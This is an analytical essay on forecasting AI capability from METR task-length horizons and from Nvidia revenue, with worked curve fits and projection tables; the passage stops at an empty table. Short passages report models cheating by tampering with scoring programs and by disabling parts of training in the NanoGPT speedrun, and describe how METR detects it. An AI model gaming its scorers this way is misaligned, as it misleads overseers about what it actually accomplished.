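Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing share trades by a factor of thirty takes eight hours. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

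METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top hundred universities. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

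Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. An attempt counted as a success if it reached a score METR had set to represent human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))**

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. METR uses the same curve as Epoch AI's mathematics index, but takes each task's difficulty from the human timings instead of estimating it from the models' results.

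Suppose a model attempts the same number of tasks at each of four lengths.

| Human time | Observed success | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 34% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 12% |

The best fit has a β of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of two hours, although none of the tasks was two hours long. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 28 minutes and a 98% horizon of about two minutes.

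Among the models Kwa and colleagues tested, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days respectively.

A model can have a shorter 80% horizon than another even if it does at least as well at every task length, because one curve with only two adjustable numbers has to fit both easy and hard tasks. Suppose a second model matches the first on the two shorter lengths but succeeds on 60 percent of the four-hour tasks and 40 percent of the sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is about 6.4 hours, but its 80% horizon is only 24 minutes, shorter than the first model's. Its success on long tasks makes the curve flatter, which lowers the predicted success on short ones.

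Something similar may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had published. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

METR's public record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. It adds that AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than people. The 50 percent chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, and results on individual tasks vary. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always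 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

### The record since GPT-4

The table combines rounded figures from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, with results for o3, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra from METR and the press accounts.

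| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours |

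METR changed its tasks in January and November 2026, so the rows are not strictly comparable. GPT-5's horizon, for example, was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

METR finds the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The result depends heavily on which models METR includes.

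| Models included | Doubling time | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | March 2025 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | January 2026 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | January 2026 |
| Recent models, in press accounts | About 110 days (3.6 months) | November 2026 |

Kwa and colleagues gave the 207-day figure a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. They had already noticed that o3 was above the line, which suggested that progress had sped up. A fit that starts later can detect such a change but relies on fewer models. They had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, so they had little confidence in a trend based on those alone.

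The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) found that its new tasks shortened the estimate for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. That is about a third of a doubling, so spread over two years it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only about four days.

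METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR did not use an S-shaped curve, which flattens at a ceiling, because growth had not slowed. When the data cover only the early part of such a curve, small changes in the data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a rough check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. That is a little slower than the press accounts suggest but much faster than the 207-day trend. Naam also describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to infer that the best models could complete tasks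 of 30 to 40 hours. This agrees with the reported working week, but Todd did not measure it. Naam thinks all these figures greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

### Dates for longer tasks

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend lines to a working day of 8 hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000. A 40-hour horizon has to double 2.1 times to reach a working month (log₂(167/40)) and 5.6 times to reach a working year (log₂(2,000/40)).

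The next table starts from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, on the assumption that the reported working week is a 50% horizon.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 207 days | November 2027 | November 2029 |

The slowest rate in the table is less than half the fastest, but switching between them moves the projected date for tasks that take a working month by only eight months, because task length has to double just twice more to get there. For tasks that take a working year, the difference is 22 months.

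As with the compute forecasts, an error in the starting figure only adds a few doublings.

| Correction | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true horizon is 20 hours, not 40 | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| The work requires 80 percent success, with a horizon five times shorter | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| The true horizon is ten times shorter | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
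| The true horizon is a hundred times shorter | 6.6 | 24 months | 45 months |

To defend a much later date, a critic therefore has to argue that growth in the time horizon will slow, that it is already slower on the work that matters, or that no horizon measured this way would be enough.

A hundredfold gap is plausible because horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. In a January 2026 post for METR on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 paper, wrote that horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, so such gaps would mean a delay of a few years rather than a permanent barrier.

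The method predicts when AI will complete tasks of a given length, which is not the same as predicting when it will reach human level. Kwa and colleagues chose a length of one month for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would exceed human performance at work such as writing large programs and making scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to become useful, so an AI that can complete month-long tasks might be able to learn a job's background in the same way. But Ngo was writing about knowledge work in general, while METR's forecast covers only software and research tasks and requires the AI to succeed only half the time.

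Longer thresholds, such as a horizon of a working year, are harder to interpret. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa points out that an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or might be able to do the job without any help. The measurement doesn't show which, because the tasks include no continuing exchange with a person.

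### How earlier extrapolations fared

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their long-run trend and expected AI to reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2029. Their 80 percent interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, though the paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the upper end. Using only the 2024–2025 trend, they got dates in 2027 or even late 2026.

Part of the difference comes from where the extrapolation begins. o3 was above the long-run line, so a forecaster who started from o3's own horizon and used the same 207-day doubling time would have reached 167 hours in December 2028, about half a year before the paper's central date. Starting from o3 assumes that its lead over the line was lasting progress, whereas starting from the line assumes that the lead was luck and later models will not sustain it.

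GPT-6 Astra provides a test of the published doubling times. Each forecast below uses one of those doubling times and starts from a model that METR measured before or soon after publishing it.

| Starting model | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 207 days (all models since 2019) | 10 hours |
| o3, April 2025 | 143 days (2024 models only) | 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 131 days (since 2023) | 22 hours |
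| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 89 days (since 2024) | 44 hours |

The reported result was about 40 hours. The forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of four, and the forecast with the fastest rate came closest. The shorter record gave the better forecast here, although forecasters often distrust a trend with only a year or two of data, usually with good reason.

The close match in the last row is partly luck. METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Extrapolating from the two ends of that interval at the same rate gives a range of 16 to 185 hours. The evidence against the 207-day trend is stronger, because seven months before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon above the 10 hours that trend predicted for September.

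In January 2026 Kwa still thought that the long-run trend was one of the paper's most important results and that the paper had done well on it. That trend had the horizon doubling every six or seven months and reaching one month in 2030. If models really did have a 40-hour horizon by September 2026, reaching one month (167 hours) only at the start of 2030 would now require a sharp slowdown, to one doubling about every 19 months. The 2025 forecast, like Cotra's biological anchors and the early forecasts for MATH, expected too little progress.

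### Too few long tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon precisely only if its tasks include many that the model fails, and in 2026 it began to run out of such tasks. Lee reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, with an estimate of 12 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 5 to 66 hours would take 13 months. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

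When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes models above that limit from its trend lines, so its projected dates are based on older models whose horizons METR could measure better.

METR needs new tasks to narrow the intervals, because repeating the same tasks adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that when a model attempted a task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of cases. This would happen in about 60 percent of cases if the attempts were independent and the chances of success followed a version of METR's curve.

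The November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. The lengths of the longer tasks are estimates, because a single timed attempt at a month-long task would cost a month of a skilled person's pay, and METR wants several successful attempts per task.

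Estimates of how long tasks take humans were already becoming more common. In the 2025 paper, about one task in eight had an estimated human time. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timings for 29 percent of the 228 tasks it used in 2026, sometimes because too few people had completed the task successfully.

The extrapolated date changed little when Kwa and colleagues simulated random errors in these estimates by multiplying every task length by a random factor, based on how much people's times vary. An error that affects only long tasks is more serious, because only recent models' horizons depend on those tasks. Kwa credits this point to his colleague Tom Cunningham, who noted that most of the longer tasks had no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

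From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to about 40 hours in 21 months, which is 5.9 doublings at 108 days each. If people could really do the long tasks in half the estimated time, the true rise is 4.9 doublings at 130 days each. If they would need twice the estimated time, it is 6.9 doublings at 92 days each. Even a doubling time of 130 days is much shorter than the 207 days of the earlier trend. The estimates for the longest tasks would have to be about seven times too high to bring the doubling time back to 207 days.

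The human times have also drawn criticism. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people from its own circles. The people METR timed were not typical of people who do such work in a company. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the software's maintainers, because the contractors first had to learn how it worked. The models' results matched the contractors' times rather than the maintainers' times.

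A 40-hour horizon might therefore correspond to only two to eight hours of work by someone who already knows the software. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach any given length of expert work 8 to 15 months later than the unadjusted horizon suggests. This is a strong objection to reading the horizon as the amount of an employee's work that AI can replace. It is a much weaker objection to the doubling time, because METR timed similar people throughout, and a bias that multiplies every task length by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend.

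On some sets of tasks, the time a task takes humans also fails to measure its difficulty for AI. OpenAI built a benchmark from freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with how often a model succeeded. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

METR cannot yet measure time horizons at very high reliability. Kwa notes that some work is worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero. Because the 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same, but it has not measured this.

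Models also cheat. They may, for instance, pass a task by tampering with the program that scores it. METR uses keyword searches and language models to find suspicious attempts, and several people review these before METR decides their scores.

How METR scores cheating can change the horizon a great deal. The second model in the worked example had a 50% horizon of 6.4 hours when all its successes were counted. Suppose reviewers find that it cheated in a third of its successes on four-hour tasks and in three quarters of its successes on sixteen-hour tasks. If they count these attempts as failures, its results become the same as the first model's, with a horizon of two hours. If they discard the attempts, the horizon is about two and a half hours. The gap between the scoring rules grows if models cheat more on the tasks they find hardest.

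### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, up to Claude Mythos Preview. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, fitting its shape to the models' successes and failures.

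The average difficulty of tasks for the models rose fairly steadily with human time for most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by fitting it to some families of related tasks and predicting the results on the rest. Their estimates were more accurate than those from a version of METR's method on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original margins of error. The two methods nearly agreed on the strongest models, so the criticism has little effect on recent horizons.

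Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method does not build in a rising trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons with an *R*² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how much better models have become at these tasks, even where its values in minutes are wrong.

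The flat stretch doesn't explain the recent acceleration either. The horizon doubled about every 190 days between GPT-4 and o1, while models were crossing most of that stretch. The 108-day doubling time since o1 comes entirely from tasks longer than 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily again.

They are more doubtful about the future. The tasks in their data go up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty must keep rising at the same rate beyond that. It might rise steeply, or it might level off again, in which case models would quickly manage longer tasks without improving much. The reported horizon of 40 hours is already outside the range they studied.

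This makes the dates for a working month and a working year more uncertain, in a way that can't be resolved from the record up to 30 hours. Suppose models keep improving at their present pace, but each doubling of length beyond 40 hours takes twice as much improvement as a doubling below 40 hours. The horizon would then double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, and would reach a working year in January 2030 instead of May 2028. If each doubling beyond 40 hours took half as much improvement instead, the horizon would reach that length in July 2027.

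## Whether the task-length trend holds for real work

METR's original tasks come with full instructions, and a program scores the result. In most jobs, an employee has to work out what a manager wants, deal with colleagues, and decide when a piece of work is good enough. A model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore only manage ordinary work that takes a person much less than 40 hours.

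Critics of the trend claim that AI's horizon on real work is shorter and that it is growing more slowly. These claims affect a forecast very differently. A shorter horizon only adds a few doublings, whereas slower growth makes every remaining doubling take longer. If the horizon is 16 times shorter, for example, AI needs four more doublings, which adds 16 months if each takes four months.

The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of a working year (2,000 hours).

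| Horizon now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 2.5 hours (16 times shorter) | 3.2 years | 6.4 years | 12.9 years |

A forecaster can accept that AI does far worse at real office work than on METR's tasks and still expect it to handle year-long projects around the end of 2029.

### How METR's tasks differ from a job

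Kwa and colleagues listed several differences between their tasks and real work, and Witkin quotes the list in his criticism. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. None of the tasks involves other agents, and having to coordinate or compete with them probably makes work harder. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

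METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the method, warned that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the older example of language models that, by 2018, had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

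The differences on METR's list are reasons to expect a shorter horizon on real work, but they don't show that the horizon grows more slowly there. METR rated its tasks on features that make real work messy and found similar trends on the messier and cleaner tasks, which is some evidence that the growth rate carries over to real work. However, a commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay criticising the measure, pointed out that METR had no very messy tasks.

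METR's choice of tasks could also exaggerate the growth rate, as with other benchmarks. Kwa explains in a January 2026 post for METR that its researchers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years, so the data mostly leave out tasks that AI won't be able to do until later.

### Tasks that need judgement

Some of the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

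These results show low ability but also some progress. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. This time it rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though a design can presumably reach that standard without being one a researcher would choose to use. A change from one verbal grade to another can't be converted into a doubling time. Faisal notes that METR has only a few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

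Epoch AI acknowledges that progress may be slower on work that is hard to check. Much of the recent improvement in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This is harder when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

METR has also tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open-ended problem with a measurable result. Volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1 percent gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

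METR then had six AI models work on the problem alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4 percent gain. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but described most as adjustments to existing settings. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

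The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The highest was $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. That is surprisingly close to the time horizons METR measured on software tasks in early 2026, given that this problem rewards original ideas. But the human cost is very uncertain, and $3,300 is just over 1% of the $250,000 worth of work that people have put into the speedrun. METR did not test the newest models, or people and AI working together.

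### What AI companies see in their own work

AI companies can see how often AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps on a computer, succeed at work their own researchers need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives success rates for agents working on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

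In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the author and investor Ramez Naam criticizes the well-known charts using OpenAI's data and similar data from Google. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The METR-style horizons he inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts.

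Naam's first claim, if right, delays the date by less than two years. At four months per doubling, a 33-fold gap (five doublings) adds about 20 months, and a 41-fold gap (5.4 doublings) adds about 21. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon make up for such gaps. Part of the gap may also arise because OpenAI's researchers know their own software, unlike the outside contractors in METR's small test, who took up to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten.

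His claim about growth matters more for timelines, and it depends on OpenAI's data, since Google published figures for only one period. A simple check is to compare results in OpenAI's own summary. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months.

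The next table shows METR's curve fitted to the two pairs of success rates, with each range placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The last column extends the result to a working year.

| Success rate required | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | Working year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | Late 2030 |
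| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2046 |

Naam's claim holds at 80% success but not at 50%. The 50% horizon doubled almost as fast as METR's, and faster than METR's long-run trend of one doubling every 207 days. It was still about 18 times shorter than the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. Familiarity with the software could explain most of that gap.

The 80% figures are much less reliable. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. A 16-minute horizon is also far below the two hours at which these data begin, so the estimate depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If agents had succeeded on 32 percent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35 percent, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time six months, which would have made progress look three times as fast. Naam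 had monthly results, which helps, but four months is still a short record.

An 80% horizon might also hardly move while AI improves if some of the tasks are infeasible. Suppose 15 percent of researchers' requests are too vague to carry out or run into broken tools. Agents can then succeed at most 85 percent of the time, so they must complete 94 percent of the feasible tasks to reach 80 percent overall. Naam tried to correct for such failures, but an error of a few percentage points in the correction would make a large difference this close to the 85 percent ceiling.

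Faisal reports that the gap between Naam's real-world figures and the original AI 2027 scenario has roughly tripled since June. Much of that increase must have occurred because the scenario's curve is so steep. On METR's trend, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and so grows only 2.2-fold from June to October. The gap between that trend and the real-world figures could have tripled in that time only if the real horizon had shrunk.

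The success rate a forecast should use depends on the work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart requiring only 50 percent success does not measure reliability at all, and that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI. Reliability matters most when mistakes do serious harm or are hard to spot. When a person can check the result in a few minutes, an agent that fails half the time can still save hours. OpenAI's researchers evidently find their agents useful, though they complained of low-quality output that needed close review. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

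However, checking and correcting an agent's work takes time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's figures for January to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A success rate that includes such tasks overstates what an agent can do alone.

The tasks in OpenAI's data also change from month to month, and OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what its researchers delegate. If researchers learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those, success rates rise even if the models haven't improved. If researchers respond to better models by delegating harder work of the same length, the rates understate the improvement. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids both problems, so neither record can replace the other.

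The work that agents do worst may matter most for timelines. The researchers who led pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a few people at a company that sells the product, but they suggest that AI has begun to contribute to research ideas in at least one area.

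### Other kinds of work

Outside software, AI can start far behind in a field and still improve quickly. METR found far shorter horizons on visual computer tasks than on software, yet the best score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld roughly tripled by the end of 2025. AI is further behind in physical work. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

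Growth rates also differ between fields, so applying the software trend to a whole occupation can be misleading. If a job needs five kinds of skill and AI improves slowly at one of them, the date when AI can do the whole job depends mainly on that skill.

Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement came from giving models tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check their answers, and not from larger models alone. These tools help most in fields like programming. If he is right, the measured gains are still real, but growth may not be as fast in work where no program can check the answer.

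OpenAI's figures show that success also varied by kind of work within a single company. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The tasks may also have differed in length, which could explain some of the variation.

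### Whether human time measures difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks and most of its technical report but call the premise flawed. They find it strange to rate a problem's difficulty by how long an expert takes to solve it. One of METR's problems asks for software that processes payments and avoids duplicates across time zones and currencies. Its instructions run to 3,000 words, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. Much of that work consists of applying rules already written down. A scientist might spend just as long looking for a single idea, but the equal times wouldn't show that the two problems are equally hard for AI.

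*The “Length” of “Horizons”* takes the objection further by questioning whether hours can measure every kind of difficulty on one scale. Tasks can be difficult because they take physical effort, a great deal of calculation, persuasion or scientific insight. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but the author doubts that it means anything to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard.

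The essay also argues that many important problems are hard to turn into benchmark tasks. A solution can be scored automatically only if someone already knows exactly what it looks like, and working that out is often a large part of the job. Developers can also train models on the same kind of criteria that benchmarks use, so AI tends to be unusually good at whatever is easy to test. The author compares METR's forecast to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict when people would reach the Moon. That comparison is too harsh for forecasts about automating software work, which METR's tasks resemble, but fairer for forecasts about inventing a new scientific theory, which none of the tasks requires.

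METR's main defence is that the time human experts need for a task is a good predictor of whether a model will succeed at it, and the two were strongly related in its 2025 results. METR's explanation was that agents seemed to struggle more often with linking many steps together than with any single step. Longer tasks have more steps, so an agent has more chances to go wrong. But this explains failures on long sequences of familiar steps better than failures on problems where nobody knows what the steps are.

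In the discussion under the essay, one of the METR paper's authors pointed to its tests on other sets of tasks, which included messier problems and real code changes from METR's own projects. Another commenter compared the trend to scaling laws, which are useful for prediction although nobody has derived them from first principles. A measure can predict well without capturing what makes a task hard. The essay's author accepted this in general but thought that scaling laws had more evidence behind them than horizon trends did, and that METR's checks were narrow for predicting the arrival of AI that could transform the world.

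A third commenter said METR's work in other fields made them somewhat more confident that horizons double in less than ten months across many kinds of work. But it gave them almost no information about how close AI was, at any particular time, to inventing new science.

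## Forecasts from AI revenue

Forecasts from AI revenue avoid the argument over whether METR's tasks resemble a job, because customers decide whether AI is worth paying for. Revenue is also the trend closest to AI's economic effect, and both sides of the debate can use it. Hanson's distant date for human-level AI rests partly on how little people have paid for AI in the past, while extending the recent rapid growth in revenue gives dates around 2030.

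Erdil (2025) used revenue to argue for long timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published in April. His median forecast was that remote work (all jobs that people can do from home) would be fully automated in about 20 years, which was early by most people's standards but late by the AI industry's.

Erdil thought the usual case for AI doing all remote work within a few years was an implicit extrapolation. People notice how far AI has come in five years and feel that little distance is left. They are extrapolating something like impressiveness, but nobody knows how impressive AI must be before it can do all remote work, and no benchmark measures that ability. Extrapolating the trend in labour's share of the US economy instead would put the date a century or more away.

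He preferred the revenue of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. The company publishes accounts every quarter, and its customers include large technology companies as well as AI developers.

### A threshold of $20 trillion

To get a date, Erdil used wages to estimate the revenue that would correspond to AI doing all remote work. Workers receive about 60 percent of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most other countries have a smaller share of such jobs. That is about 17 percent of last year's world output, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts at $118 trillion.

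He then projected that Nvidia's revenue would reach the $20 trillion threshold in seven or eight years if it grew at a constant percentage rate. In the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia took in $35.1 billion, or $140 billion annualised. Revenue would have to double 7.2 times from there to reach the threshold, or about once a year.

But since early 2023, Nvidia's revenue had looked like it was growing linearly, with the annualised figure rising by about $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion a year. At that pace, the threshold would be about 250 years away. Erdil thought this forecast was clearly too pessimistic, but he also thought constant percentage growth was unrealistic.

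In his preferred case, the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. (Under linear growth it falls by half.) Each doubling then takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as long as the one before. If the first takes *D* years and *n* doublings remain, the wait is

**D × (1.43ⁿ − 1) / (1.43 − 1)**

With a first doubling of one year and 7.2 doublings to go, this gives about 28 years, somewhat longer than Erdil's median. A slowdown of 24 percent per doubling gives 20 years. Erdil accepted that the exact figure changes the date, but claimed that any slowdown would imply a forecast of several decades. That claim is too strong, since a slowdown of 10 percent per doubling gives only ten years.

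Erdil reached a similar date by extrapolating computing power. He assumed that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaces. If chips keep improving at the present rate, in twenty years $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ operations a second, about ten times his estimate for all human brains together. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, which equals four million brains by the same estimate. Like Cotra's anchors, this forecast depends on an uncertain comparison with the brain.

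Erdil put the chance of full automation within ten years at around 30 percent. Automation that soon would require AI revenue to keep growing at nearly its current rate, and he said he would be surprised if the industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years.

### The same sum in late 2026

Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. That is $463 billion annualised, 5.4 doublings below the threshold. The table shows the same calculation starting from both quarters, using each rule's pace at the time.

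| Growth of Nvidia's revenue | Wait from October 2024 | Wait from October 2026 | Date now implied |
|---|---|---|---|
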